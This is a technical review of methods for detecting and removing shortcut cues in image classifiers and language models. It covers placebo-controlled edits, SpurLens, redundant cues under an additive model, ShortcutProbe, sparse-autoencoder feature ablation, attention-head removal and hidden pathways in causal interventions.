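For these datasets, a language model matched each hypothesis to one of three ready-made operations: swapping the background, toggling a watermark or swapping an object beside a car. This avoids a generative editor's failed edits, but it also makes discovery much easier because someone has already built an operation for each true shortcut.

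It also means different hypotheses can share a test. "Waterfront scenes", "a seaside setting" and "a forested environment" all led to the same background swap, so the test could show that the background mattered but not which part of it. Across the nine runs, 89 testable hypotheses corresponded to only 26 distinct edits, and the test rejected none of the hypotheses.

### Placebo comparisons

If a test rejects no candidate cues, they might all be real, or the test might confirm almost anything. Alavi originally compared each edit with two irrelevant ones, a slight change in brightness and a slight blur. To check this comparison, Alavi tried placebo edits that replaced a background with another of the same type, moved a watermark without removing it, or swapped one object for another of the same kind. These edits left the suspected cue in place, so a good test should have rejected all 30, but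 the original test confirmed 10.

How the images were selected explains much of this. The history contains the images with the highest margins, so almost any large edit lowers their margins. The trouble images have very low margins, which a large edit tends to raise. A slight change in brightness is too small to show either effect. In one run on Waterbirds, replacing the background with another of the same type lowered the history images' margins by 1.87 on average, while switching it between land and water lowered them by 8.65.

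Alavi then required an edit to beat the placebo as well as the brightness change and the blur. In 64 new tests of placebos, the original rule confirmed 14 and the stricter rule confirmed none. With only 64 tests, the stricter rule's true rate of false confirmations could still be as high as 4.6 percent. In later rounds, after retraining had made the models largely insensitive to certain edits, the original rule still confirmed 9 of 28 repeat tests of those edits, and the stricter rule confirmed none.

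The stricter rule still confirmed every edit from the first round, so the original discoveries did not depend on the weak comparison. However, Alavi chose the rule after seeing the results, and the shortcuts in these benchmarks are strong. If removing a cue changed the margin by 2 instead of 8.65, the choice of comparison could determine whether the edit was confirmed.

### SpurLens and comparisons between different images

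Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, looked for shortcut cues in multimodal language models, which answer questions about images. For each kind of object, GPT-4 suggests 32 things that often appear with it, such as a road with a fire hydrant. After filtering the list, an object detector ranks photographs of the object by how clearly each suggested cue is present. The method then asks the model whether it sees the object, and calculates

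gap = accuracy on the K images with the strongest sign of the cue − accuracy on the K images with the weakest.

It reports the cue with the largest gap. On COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, GPT-4o-mini recognized the object in 88.0 percent of images with the selected cue and 67.6 percent of those without it, averaged over object types. The gap was 10.5 percentage points for the newer Qwen3.5.

A second version of the test uses images that don't contain the object. On a subset of ImageNet, GPT-4o-mini falsely detected the object in 5.2 percent of images with the selected cue and 0.2 percent of those without it. For LLaVA, another model tested, a bird feeder was the strongest trigger for falsely detecting a bird.

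All these comparisons are correlational because the images with the cue are different photographs from those without it. Llama-3.2 recognized fire hydrants 96 percent of the time in street scenes and 83 percent in unusual settings such as a warehouse. A hydrant in a warehouse might also be smaller, partly hidden or of an unfamiliar design. Editing the street out of a photograph would keep the hydrant the same.

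Hosseini and colleagues checked the detector by having people label the cues. Gaps computed from the human labels had a correlation of 0.988 with the original gaps. This confirms that the detector usually sorts the images correctly, but people labeled the same photographs, so the check cannot rule out other differences between the two groups of images.

In another experiment, they reduced the problem of hard-to-see objects by removing the image tokens that covered the object before asking whether it was there. On COCO, Qwen2-VL still answered "yes" for 35.3 percent of images with the cue and 15.1 percent of those without it. This difference cannot come from how clearly the object was visible, because it had been removed. But the shape of the gap left by the missing tokens may have helped the model guess, and the scenes still differed in other ways besides the cue.

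### Chance findings among many candidates

Selecting the largest of many gaps also exaggerates its size. Suppose a model recognizes an object in 90 percent of images whether or not any cue is present. With 50 images in each group, the gap for one cue has a standard error of √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1/50) = 0.06, or 6 percentage points. The largest of 32 independent gaps averages about two standard errors above zero, so the method would produce a gap of about 12 points for a model that relies on none of the cues.

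GPT-4o-mini's average gap on the ImageNet subset, measured with 50 images per group, was 11.9 points. The size of this gap is probably overstated, but Hosseini and colleagues compared their gaps with a random baseline and found evidence of a real signal. The effect of chance is also smaller because the filters shorten the list of cues, many of the remaining cues occur together, and each image's score averages three questions.

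They found that the gaps shrink as K grows and level off at about 60 images per group. They attribute this to smaller groups containing more extreme images, but selecting the largest of several noisy gaps would produce the same decline. A simple remedy is to choose the cue on half of the images and measure its gap on the other half, much as UNMASK retests its correlations on new data.

Alavi uses the Holm correction, which is stricter than Benjamini–Hochberg. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until one fails. This keeps the probability of even one false confirmation below 5 percent, provided that each p-value is valid. Despite this correction, the original test confirmed a third of the placebos. Its p-values were invalid because it compared a background swap with a slight change in brightness, which produced tiny p-values even for edits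 that left the cue in place.

### Cues that never become candidates

The method can only test cues that it can express. UNMASK needs a pattern that a line of code can check, which excludes topic, writing style and anything else that depends on meaning. SpurLens discards features such as sunlight because an object detector cannot put a box around them. A model that depended on lighting would therefore pass both kinds of test.

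Ravuru and Srivastava searched for patterns in RewardBench2, a set of preferred and rejected answers for evaluating reward models. In the part about following precise instructions, none of their 95 candidate patterns was significantly associated with the preferred answer. They acknowledge that this part may have no surface cue, or one that their patterns cannot express.

Asking a different language model for candidates may not help much. Hosseini and colleagues report that about half of the cues suggested by Gemini 2.5 Flash for one dataset were nearly identical to GPT-4's. They take this as a sign that their results don't depend on the choice of language model. The overlap also suggests that the two models would overlook many of the same cues.

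Even a cue that reaches the test may get credit for another cue's effect. When several patterns occur in one text, UNMASK normally tries to remove them together and credits the whole change in probability to each pattern it removed. Suppose a comment contains an insult and the name of an ethnic group, and removing both lowers the probability of "toxic" by 50 points. If the insult accounts for 45 of those points and the name for 5, the test still records 50 for each.

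On CivilComments, four overlapping patterns about race and ethnicity had effects between 46 and 52 points on BERT, as would be expected if their effects came largely from the same edits. Ravuru and Srivastava describe each figure as an upper limit on the pattern's own effect. They also ran a stricter test on BERT that removed one pattern and kept the others. Nine of the ten patterns passed, but the one for interjections, which had an effect of 24.3 points in the joint test, did not (p = 0.068). However, removing one pattern at a time can underestimate its effect if the remaining cues carry the same information.

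## When several cues carry the same information

If enough cues carry the same information, removing them one at a time may show no effect. Suppose a bird classifier has learned that pictures of waterbirds have water in the background, a photo agency's watermark and a blue tint. If an evaluator replaces the water with a forest, the watermark and the tint still point to "waterbird", and the answer may stay the same. The same may happen if the evaluator removes only the watermark or only the tint. All three tests are then negative, although the classifier relies on all three cues.

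### The additive model

Alavi describes this situation with a linear model in which the core feature and the cues vote on the label. Each has a weight w, which measures how much the model relies on it, and a sign z, which is +1 if the feature points to the correct label and −1 if it points to the wrong one. The model's score is

score = w_core z_core + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_k z_k,

and the prediction is correct when the score is positive. Suppose the bird has a weight of 3, the background 2, the watermark 1.5 and the tint 1. Flipping a cue makes it point to the other class, for example by putting the waterbird in front of a forest.

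| Flipped cues | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 + 2 + 1.5 + 1 = 7.5 | Correct |
| Background | 3 − 2 + 1.5 + 1 = 3.5 | Correct |
| Watermark | 3 + 2 − 1.5 + 1 = 4.5 | Correct |
| Tint | 3 + 2 + 1.5 − 1 = 5.5 | Correct |
| Background and watermark | 3 − 2 − 1.5 + 1 = 0.5 | Correct |
| All three | 3 − 2 − 1.5 − 1 = −1.5 | Wrong |

Flipping any one or two of the cues leaves the prediction unchanged. An evaluator who flips one cue at a time and counts changed predictions would therefore find no reliance on any of them. But each flip changes the score by twice the cue's weight: 4 points for the background, 3 for the watermark and 2 for the tint. An evaluator who measures the change in score would find all three cues and could rank them by weight.

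Masking reveals even less than flipping. A masked cue adds nothing to the score instead of counting against the label, so masking all three leaves a score of 3 and a correct prediction. Δ would be zero for every combination of masks, although the classifier misclassifies the picture when all three cues are flipped.

Alavi derives the weights from the training data under two different assumptions. If every feature sometimes mismatches the label, and these mismatches are independent, a feature that matches the label in a share p of the examples gets the weight ln(p/(1 − p)). The weights 3, 2, 1.5 and 1 correspond to features that match the label in 95, 88, 82 and 73 percent of examples. If every feature always matches the label, long training by gradient descent gives each one an influence proportional to the square of its magnitude in the input. A conspicuous cue can then outweigh the bird,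 even though the bird alone would suffice to classify every training picture.

Counting changed predictions fails more completely when the features always agree. There are then no close votes for a single flip to decide, so the count can be zero however many pictures the evaluator tests. When the features sometimes disagree, the test data contain some close votes. With the weights above, flipping the background would change about 7.5 percent of predictions on pictures like those in training, and a large enough test would detect this.

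Changes in probability can be nearly as uninformative as counts. When the features err independently, the score is the log-odds of the correct label. Flipping the background, the heaviest cue, lowers the score from 7.5 to 3.5, but the probability falls only from 0.9994 to 0.971. That drop of 2.9 percentage points would just miss the 3-point threshold in Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK. Evaluators with access to the raw score should measure the change in that instead.

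### An experiment with eight cues

Alavi compared the two measures on a network trained to tell cats from dogs in small photographs. The training pictures contained eight artificial cues, including a coloured corner patch, a tint, a border and a faint grating. Each cue matched the label in 95 percent of pictures. The network scored 99.9 percent on new pictures of the same kind, but 0 percent when all eight cues matched the wrong animal.

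Randomizing any one cue changed at most 1.3 percent of the original network's predictions. This is unsurprising under the additive model. If the eight cues had equal weights and the animal had no weight, flipping one more cue could change the prediction only in the roughly 0.6 percent of pictures where at least three cues already pointed the wrong way.

The test that counted changed predictions found none of the eight cues in three of five runs, only the corner patch in another, and all eight in the remaining run. The test based on score changes found all eight in every run, within two or three rounds of testing and retraining. Retraining on pictures with randomized cues then raised worst-group accuracy from 0 to 71.2 percent, close to the roughly 73 percent that such a network can reach from the animal alone.

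The later rounds mattered because the original network did not use every cue. It clearly used the grating in only one of the three runs that Alavi checked. The retrained networks presumably began to use it once the stronger cues stopped predicting the label. A negative result for a cue therefore applies only to the model tested and may not hold after retraining.

Counting changed predictions works well enough when there is only one cue. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) measures reliance on a single planted patch, with no other planted cue to counteract it, by adding the patch to 9,000 photographs and counting how many predictions change. The patch changed 33.5 percent of predictions for a model that had learned the shortcut and 1.2 percent for a clean model.

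### How neutralizing one cue exposes another

Redundant cues also make it harder to judge a repair. Developers can retrain a model on data in which a cue no longer predicts the label, so that the cue's weight falls towards zero. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that such repairs can make a model look more dependent on another cue.

UrbanCars is a set of composite pictures in which a model has to classify a car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. The background and an object beside the car each match the label in 95 percent of training pictures. One of the repairs tested on it, group distributionally robust optimization, gives extra weight to the groups of pictures on which the model does worst, and needs cue labels to define those groups. The table shows how many points of accuracy the model lost when the cues were misleading,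 compared with its accuracy on pictures like those in training.

| Cue labels used in training | Background misleading | Object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Training with background labels reduced the loss from a misleading background but more than doubled the loss from a misleading object. Training with object labels did the reverse. Li and colleagues interpret this as the model relying more on whichever cue was not labeled. A related effect was already known in regression. According to Alavi, a 2021 paper by Khani and Liang showed that removing a spurious feature can hurt some groups more than others.

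The additive model offers another explanation. Suppose the car has a weight of 1.5, the background 2 and the object 1. If only the background is misleading, the score is 1.5 − 2 + 1 = 0.5 and the prediction is correct. Neutralizing the object removes its contribution and leaves 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, which is an error. The background's weight is still 2, so the model relies on it no more than before. In general, neutralizing a helpful cue causes an error when the score was positive but no larger than that cue's weight.

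When both cues in a picture mislead, neutralizing either one raises the score. The score is 1.5 − 2 − 1 = −1.5 before the repair, the lowest possible for a picture of an intact car, and −0.5 after neutralizing the object. Worst-group accuracy therefore cannot fall in the additive model. Neutralizing the background instead would leave a score of 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 in the worst case, so every prediction would be correct even though the model still used the object. A repair removes all errors once the core feature outweighs the remaining cues combined.

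Alavi tested these predictions on composite photographs of birds. The background matched the label in 95 percent of training pictures, and a semi-transparent watermark matched the label in 90 percent. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Neutralized cue | Only background misleading | Only watermark misleading | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9 | 97.3 | 66.5 |
| Background | – | 93.5 | 93.4 |
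| Watermark | 86.2 | – | 85.8 |
| Both | 98.6 | 98.4 | 98.2 |

Neutralizing the background lowered accuracy on pictures with a misleading watermark from 97.3 to 93.5 percent, but it raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5 to 93.4 percent. An evaluator who tested only the watermark would conclude that the change had made the model worse. After the change, the two accuracies are almost identical, as they should be if the background no longer affects the answer.

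Worst-group accuracy can be misleading on its own too. When Alavi neutralized four of the eight cues in the cat and dog pictures, worst-group accuracy stayed at 0 percent, but average accuracy over the groups where only the remaining four cues were misleading fell from 89.7 to 47.3 percent. Alavi recommends reporting the accuracy of every group.

The evidence from ordinary photographs is weaker. Li and colleagues found that many ImageNet training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark. Adding a similar watermark to all the test photographs lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1 to 49.4 percent, so the watermark is a strong cue. They then retrained the last layer of such a network on photographs with altered textures. This reduced the network's dependence on texture, but the watermark now raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30, which they count as increased reliance.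 ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs per class, so the difference is three photographs. The overall accuracy lost to the watermark hardly changed, rising from 25.4 to 25.9 points.

### Cues that a model learns at different times

Methods that infer a cue from an early model's errors can find only what the model has learned by then. On UrbanCars, Li and colleagues found that after one pass through the training data, the model's answers matched the background in 82.6 percent of validation pictures and the object in 60.6 percent. After two passes, both figures were about 71 percent.

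Just Train Twice did better than ordinary training on one cue and worse on the other, depending on which pass supplied the errors. Ordinary training lost 15.3 points to a misleading background and 11.2 to a misleading object. With errors from the first pass, the final Just Train Twice model lost 8.1 and 13.3 points, respectively. With errors from the second pass, it lost 23.3 and 5.3.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports a similar limit for a measure of how readily a network learns a cue. When there are several shortcuts, the measure cannot detect one that the network learns later than another. On Waterbirds, the class imbalance was itself a shortcut. Because most of the pictures show landbirds, a network without pretraining first learned to answer "landbird" for every picture.

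The additive model can include such an imbalance as a constant vote for the larger class, which no edit to a picture can remove. In Alavi's bird photographs, the smaller class makes up 21 percent of the data, so this vote has a weight of ln(0.79/0.21) = 1.3.

### Cue substitution in a language model

A language model may compensate for a missing cue without retraining. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, asked GPT-5-mini to answer survey questions as a particular real respondent to the European Social Survey. Each description listed 31 of the respondent's attributes, such as age, health and personal values. These attributes are legitimate information, not shortcut cues, but withholding one raises the same problem as removing a cue.

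In an early experiment, Suchecki and Florès ranked the attributes by how much each contributed to predicting the model's answers, then withheld the top one. For 13 of the 15 questions, the attribute that had ranked second became the top predictor. They call this cue substitution and consider it their most direct evidence that the model uses cues in a fixed order.

The result is weaker evidence of substitution than it seems, because the second most influential attribute would usually become the most influential even if the model weighted the remaining attributes as before. If three attributes have weights of 3, 2 and 1, withholding the heaviest leaves the one with weight 2 as the heaviest. Demonstrating substitution requires showing that the remaining attributes influence the answers more than they did before.

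Suchecki and Florès made that comparison in a later experiment. They withheld the three leading attributes for each question and measured how much of the variation in the model's answers the other 28 explained, as a fraction of the variance in real people's answers. The 28 attributes explained 0.184 when the model saw the full description and 0.230 when it saw only those 28. This increase is unlikely to be due to chance (95 percent confidence interval 0.030 to 0.062).

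All 31 attributes together had explained 0.427, so the three withheld ones had contributed 0.427 − 0.184 = 0.243 that the others could not account for. The increase of 0.046 compensated for only about 19 percent of that. An evaluator who measured the total loss would therefore underestimate the importance of the three attributes, but not by much on average.

Individual questions differed widely from the average. The explained variation fell to about a tenth of its former value for a question about loyalty to leaders, but rose by a quarter for one about admitting immigrants of a different ethnic group. A model with fixed weights could produce such a rise only if the withheld attributes had been offsetting the others. It seems more likely that the model used a somewhat different rule when those attributes were missing.

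Counts of changed answers need a baseline in this setting. Deleting the three attributes changed 52.9 percent of GPT-5-mini's answers, but 29.5 percent differed even between two identical requests.

### Testing cues together

The obvious remedy for redundancy is to change several cues at once. On UrbanCars, the separate drops in accuracy from a misleading background and a misleading object add up to 26.5 points, but accuracy drops by 69.2 points when both mislead. The separate drops can add up to far less than the joint drop even if the cues' effects on the model's score add up exactly, because a prediction changes only when the total score crosses zero.

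With k cues there are 2ᵏ − 1 sets to flip, which is 7 for three cues, 255 for eight and more than a million for twenty. Testing only pairs would take 190 tests for twenty cues, but it would miss the problem in the waterbird example, where flipping any two cues leaves the prediction unchanged.

Flipping all the candidates together and then restoring them one at a time takes fewer tests. In the waterbird example, flipping all three cues gives a score of −1.5, and restoring any one of them makes the prediction correct again. Four tests are therefore enough to show that each cue contributes to the error. With eight cues this can fail, because the seven that remain flipped may still outweigh the core feature. Editing many cues at once also makes it more likely that the edit damages the core feature or produces an input the model cannot process normally.

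If the effects on the score add up, the evaluator can measure each cue separately and calculate the effect of any combination. Alavi tested this on cat and dog pictures with four cues. The effects of single flips on each picture predicted accuracy for combinations of flipped cues almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), so four measurements could replace the fifteen needed to test every possible set of flips.

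The evaluator still needs to propose the right candidate cues. A cue that nobody has proposed still contributes to the score, and it can keep predictions unchanged even when the evaluator flips all the others together. Score changes are less vulnerable to this masking because, in the additive model, the effect of flipping one cue does not depend on the values of the others.

However, a change in score does not necessarily mean a risk of errors. If the waterbird classifier used only the watermark and the tint besides the bird, flipping the watermark would change the score by 3 points and flipping the tint would change it by 2, but with both flipped the score would still be positive, at 3 − 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. Score changes show which cues the model relies on, and flipping those cues together tests whether that reliance leads to wrong answers.

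### Where the additive model fails

The additive model predicts the direction of changes in real networks better than their size. In the experiment with four cues, Alavi examined 512 cases in which neutralizing one more cue could affect a group of pictures. Accuracy changed significantly in 72.5 percent of them, and 97.6 percent of those changes went in the predicted direction. The correlation between the predicted and observed sizes was 0.85.

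Accuracy changed in some groups where the model predicted no effect, falling by 8.5 points on average, mostly when Alavi neutralized the last remaining cue. The prediction assumes that the core feature, the animal, always points to the right label, but the network could recognize the animal only about 73 percent of the time. In the other pictures, the network had been relying on the cues to get the label right.

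The predictions are also less reliable when retraining is incomplete. In simulations, 98.4 percent of the predicted declines in accuracy occurred when Alavi edited every training example. Editing only half of the examples left the cues with some of their weight, and only 35 percent of the declines occurred.

A weighted sum cannot represent a feature that depends on how parts of the input combine. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a core feature of this kind, in which the label depends on whether two parts of the input match, and neither part predicts the label alone.

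Shortcut cues can work the same way. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber planted in SNLI pairs of code words in which each word was uninformative without the other. Removing either word destroys the whole cue, so testing one word at a time would easily find it. But adding the effects of the two removals would count the cue twice.

Experiments on models' internal features show that removing features one at a time can mislead in both directions. In a biology model, *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) found that adding the effects of removing two related features separately always overstated the effect of removing both. The median ratio of the joint effect to the sum was 0.74 across 20 pairs. In a language model, *Many Are My Names* (2026) found that removing one feature rarely changed a behaviour known to be tied to it, so single removals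 understated the feature's role.

Alavi's derivation of the weights from agreement rates also requires the cues to err independently, which they often don't in ordinary data. Water, reeds and reflections tend to appear in the same photographs, so the data may not determine how a model divides the weight among them. *MiMu* (2025), a method for reducing transformers' reliance on several shortcuts, has a related difficulty because a single token can contain information from more than one shortcut. Editing that token changes several votes at once, which creates the same problem as removing several patterns together in UNMASK.

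## Intervening on the model's internal representations

Some cues, such as a scanner's noise, are too faint or too spread out for an evaluator to mask or edit. But if a network uses such a cue, the cue can only affect the output through the network's internal calculations, and an evaluator can change those without changing the input.

An *activation* is a number that one unit of the network computes for a given input. A *direction* is a fixed pattern across many activations, and a network can represent a feature by how strongly that pattern is present. An *attention head* is a component of a transformer that moves information from some tokens to others.

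### Searching for a shortcut subspace

*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) divides a classifier into its last layer and everything before it. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of activations, v, and the last layer computes the class scores from v. Suppose the model classifies a gull and a sparrow, both photographed by the sea, as waterbirds. Something the two lists share must support that classification, and it probably doesn't represent the bird.

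The method learns K directions, the columns of a table A, and keeps only the part of v that lies in the space they span:

s = Pv, where P = A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ.

It chooses A to minimize

(average loss when the last layer sees only s and should repeat the model's answer) + η‖s − v‖².

The first term selects for a part of the activations that is enough to produce the answer by itself, in both right and wrong cases. The second keeps s close to the original activations, with weight η. Zheng and colleagues then retrain the last layer to minimize the ratio of its ordinary loss on v to its loss on s, so that it answers correctly from the full activations and badly from the suspected shortcut.

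This requires class labels but no labels for the cue. It also requires held-out images, because a model makes few mistakes on its training images. Using training images instead barely improved the results on Waterbirds. Zheng and colleagues sorted half of the validation images in each class by loss, treated the high-loss half as errors and the low-loss half as correct answers, and kept the most confident predictions from each. Like Just Train Twice, the method therefore needs images on which the shortcut fails. If the model makes no errors, the high-loss half also consists of correct answers, and the two halves may share the core feature.

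The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. The middle column shows the best of three other methods, which also had no cue labels.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best other method | ShortcutProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 80.3 | 90.3 | 90.8 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 45.6 | 77.8 | 83.4 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 22.0 | 72.7 | 75.0 |
| MNLI | 67.0 | 72.6 | 74.3 |
| CivilComments | 58.5 | 76.6 | 79.9 |

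The large gains over ordinary training are weak evidence that the method found the shortcut, because retraining on CheXpert still helped when Zheng and colleagues used random directions instead of learned ones. A more direct test would subtract s from v in the original model and compare the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing a random subspace of the same size.

The directions also have no readable names, since each mixes up to 2,048 activations in the ResNet-50 networks used for these image tests. Individual columns of A don't have a fixed meaning, because multiplying A by an invertible K × K matrix can change its columns without changing P. An evaluator could look at the images with the largest s and guess what they have in common, as with a cluster of failures.

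Zheng and colleagues point out that the best K on CheXpert was 6, the number of spurious attributes in that dataset. The match may be a coincidence, because the six attributes are combinations of three racial categories and two genders, which three directions could represent (two for race and one for gender).

### Removing features that a person judges irrelevant

A person can judge an internal feature more easily if it responds to something recognizable. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, obtained such features with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a list of activations x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

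x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε.

Each vᵢ is a learned direction, fᵢ is its strength for this input (usually zero), b is a constant and ε is what the autoencoder does not capture. Ablating feature i means setting fᵢ to zero and leaving the rest of the sum unchanged.

Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on the activations of a small language model, Pythia-70M, to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. They estimated how much each feature affected the classifier and selected the 67 most influential. After reading texts that activated each one, they judged 55 irrelevant to profession and ablated them. These included features that promote words associated with women.

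They tested the result on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The second column below shows how often the answer matched the person's gender. A classifier that ignored gender would match 50 percent of the time.

| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features ablated | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
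| Ablated, then retrained on the same biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

This addresses the problem that Lin and colleagues' digits illustrate. The training data could not show whether profession or gender was the intended feature, so a person had to supply that information. But the people judging the features had built the dataset and knew that gender was the cue. Reviewers who did not know this might have kept some of the 55 features or removed useful ones. Reviewers would also never see a cue that the autoencoder left in ε, which accounted for 1 to 15 percent of the variance in the activations.

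Later versions give up some of the method's independence from a named cue. *SAEBench* (2025) replaces the human judge with an automatic choice of the features most associated with a known spurious attribute, and scores an autoencoder by

(accuracy after ablation − original accuracy) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − original accuracy).

With the figures for profession above, this would be (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) applies the idea to images. It ablates features that are more active in images with the spurious attribute than in images without it. Finding those features requires labels for the attribute.

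The automatic score proved unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that it fell during training for two of four autoencoders, even at its standard setting of ten ablated features. On artificial data with known features, worse autoencoders scored higher when many features were ablated. These findings remove a convenient way to check whether an autoencoder separates shortcut cues from core features, but they do not refute the experiment on biographies.

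The features also depend on the autoencoder's random seed. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) paired similar features from two autoencoders trained on the same vision model. Removing one feature had nearly the same effect on the model's output as removing its partner in only 12 to 70 percent of pairs, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. An evaluator using a different seed could therefore review different features and reach a different verdict.

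Removing a single feature often has little effect. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), suppressing one of eight selected features throughout the image lowered the score for the correct class by only 0.098 on average, far less than blurring the input did. Suppressing random features had almost no effect, so the selected ones did matter slightly. But the evidence was spread over many features, so removing one left the others in place, as happens with redundant cues in the input.

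### Removing attention heads

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, planted irrelevant details in physics problems and looked for the attention heads that made a language model respond to them. Their benchmark has 155 families of four prompts that differ in one detail, and algebra software confirms that the detail cannot change the answer. One family asks for the torque on a system and mentions a separate wrench in the next workshop. The correct answer is 6.928 newton-metres, and the wrench's torque is 3.5, 6.9, 10 or 14, depending on the prompt. These distractors are not shortcut cues in the strict sense, because nothing shows that they predicted answers in the model's training data, but any response to them is still reliance on something irrelevant.

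The measure is the largest fall in the log-probability of the correct answer when the detail changes from its first value:

S = max [log p(correct answer | first prompt) − log p(correct answer | another prompt)].

Mishra and colleagues call a family sensitive if S is at least 0.5, meaning the probability falls by a factor of 1.65 or more. Of 140 families, 70 were sensitive for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 32 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only 25 were sensitive for both.

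S can be large even when the model loses little confidence. In the torque family, changing the wrench's value from 3.5 to 6.9 lowered Qwen's log-probability for the exact correct answer from −45.5 to −55.6, an S of 10.0. But the model had given that answer almost no probability to begin with, and all four of its own answers were wrong.

Mishra and colleagues removed four attention heads in layer 16 of Qwen and measured recovery, the fraction of S that disappeared. They tested 20 strongly sensitive families with a distractor in the same units as the answer. A recovery of 1 means the fall in confidence is gone.

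| Intervention | Mean recovery |
|---|---|
| Remove heads 11, 13, 24 and 26 in layer 16 | 1.870 |
| Remove head 11 alone | 1.848 |
| Random changes of equal size in layer 16 | 0.021 |
| Same removal in layer 10 | 0.374 |
| Insert activations from an insensitive family with a distractor | 0.590 |
| Insert activations from a family with the same answer | 0.405 |
| Insert activations from an unrelated family | −0.037 |

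Head 11 accounts for nearly all of the effect, and removing any combination of the other three heads recovered at most 0.24. Accuracy on 40 other families barely changed (70.0 percent before the removal and 71.3 percent after), so the removal did not generally damage the model.

A recovery of 1.87, however, means that the removal reversed the distractor's effect. If S was 2 before the removal, it is 2 − 1.87 × 2 = −1.74 afterwards, so the model is now more confident with the other distractor values than with the first. Limiting each family's recovery to 1 gives a mean of 0.969. S also measures only differences in confidence between prompts, so it could shrink because confidence on the first prompt fell. The recovery figures show that the head carries the distractor's influence, but not that the removal restores the right level of confidence.

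Removing the same heads also worked on distractors in other units, such as the temperature of a wall, with recovery above 0.5 in all five families tested. It largely failed when the prompt gave the relevant quantity in another unit, such as 0.2 kilowatts instead of 200 watts, with recovery below 0.35 in four of those five families. The model has to convert this quantity rather than ignore it, so a different mechanism would not be surprising. Similar removals had no reliable effect in Llama or in a DeepSeek model.

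Random changes may also be too weak a control. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) studied models that had followed a false hint to a wrong answer and then had to explain that answer. In one model, intervening along a direction fitted to the hint's content had a clearly larger effect than using a random direction. But a placebo edit, which used a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled hint labels, reproduced 61 to 76 percent of that effect.

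### Success through hidden pathways

An intervention can change a model's answer in the expected way through a route the model does not normally use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls such routes *hidden pathways*, which are units or directions that are inactive on natural inputs but influence the output when an intervention alters the activations. An evaluator who finds a direction that controls the answer may therefore wrongly conclude that the model relies on the feature that direction seems to represent.

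Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by planting hidden pathways in four language models. In their simplest design, each added unit computes

a = max(0, u·x − b),

where x is the list of activations it reads, u is a direction and b is slightly above the highest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt. If that value never exceeds 4 and b is 4.5, the unit's output is zero on every benchmark prompt. An intervention that pushes u·x to 6 gives an output of 1.5, which can tip the answer. Switching the added units off then reveals whether a successful intervention depended on them.

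The interventions tested include distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find a direction in the model's activations that controls the answer. For example, swapping activations along this direction between a prompt about a king and one about a queen should change "he" to "she". Researchers usually take success as a sign that the model itself uses that direction to represent gender.

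Liu and Chen also ran a restricted search that excluded the 32 directions with the most variation and the direction found in the unmodified model. If the true gender signal lies in the excluded directions, this search should fail. These are the results on the gender task for the simplest type of pathway. Each share is the proportion of successes in which the planted units supplied more than half of the margin between the two answers.

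| Model | Search succeeds | Share through planted units | Restricted search succeeds | Share through planted units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 91.2% | 90.2% | 13.5% | 100% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 78.1% | 80.5% | 19.7% | 84.8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 84.5% | 96.6% | 17.1% | 97.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.2% | 99.3% | 9.5% | 100% |

Two other designs that push existing neurons beyond their normal range gave a similar share for the unrestricted search, so the overall range was 81 to 100 percent. The restricted search mostly recovered the planted pathway instead of the model's own representation of gender, and a success rate of up to 26 percent could easily have been mistaken for a real finding.

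The share of successes that go through the planted pathways depends on how strong the natural signal is. When the task was to choose between "is" and "are", these pathways accounted for only 0.2 to 7 percent of the unrestricted search's successes in GPT-2, but 47 to 76 percent in Qwen. Liu and Chen also made the planted pathways powerful, so the experiment shows how a search behaves when an easy route exists but doesn't measure how often such routes occur.

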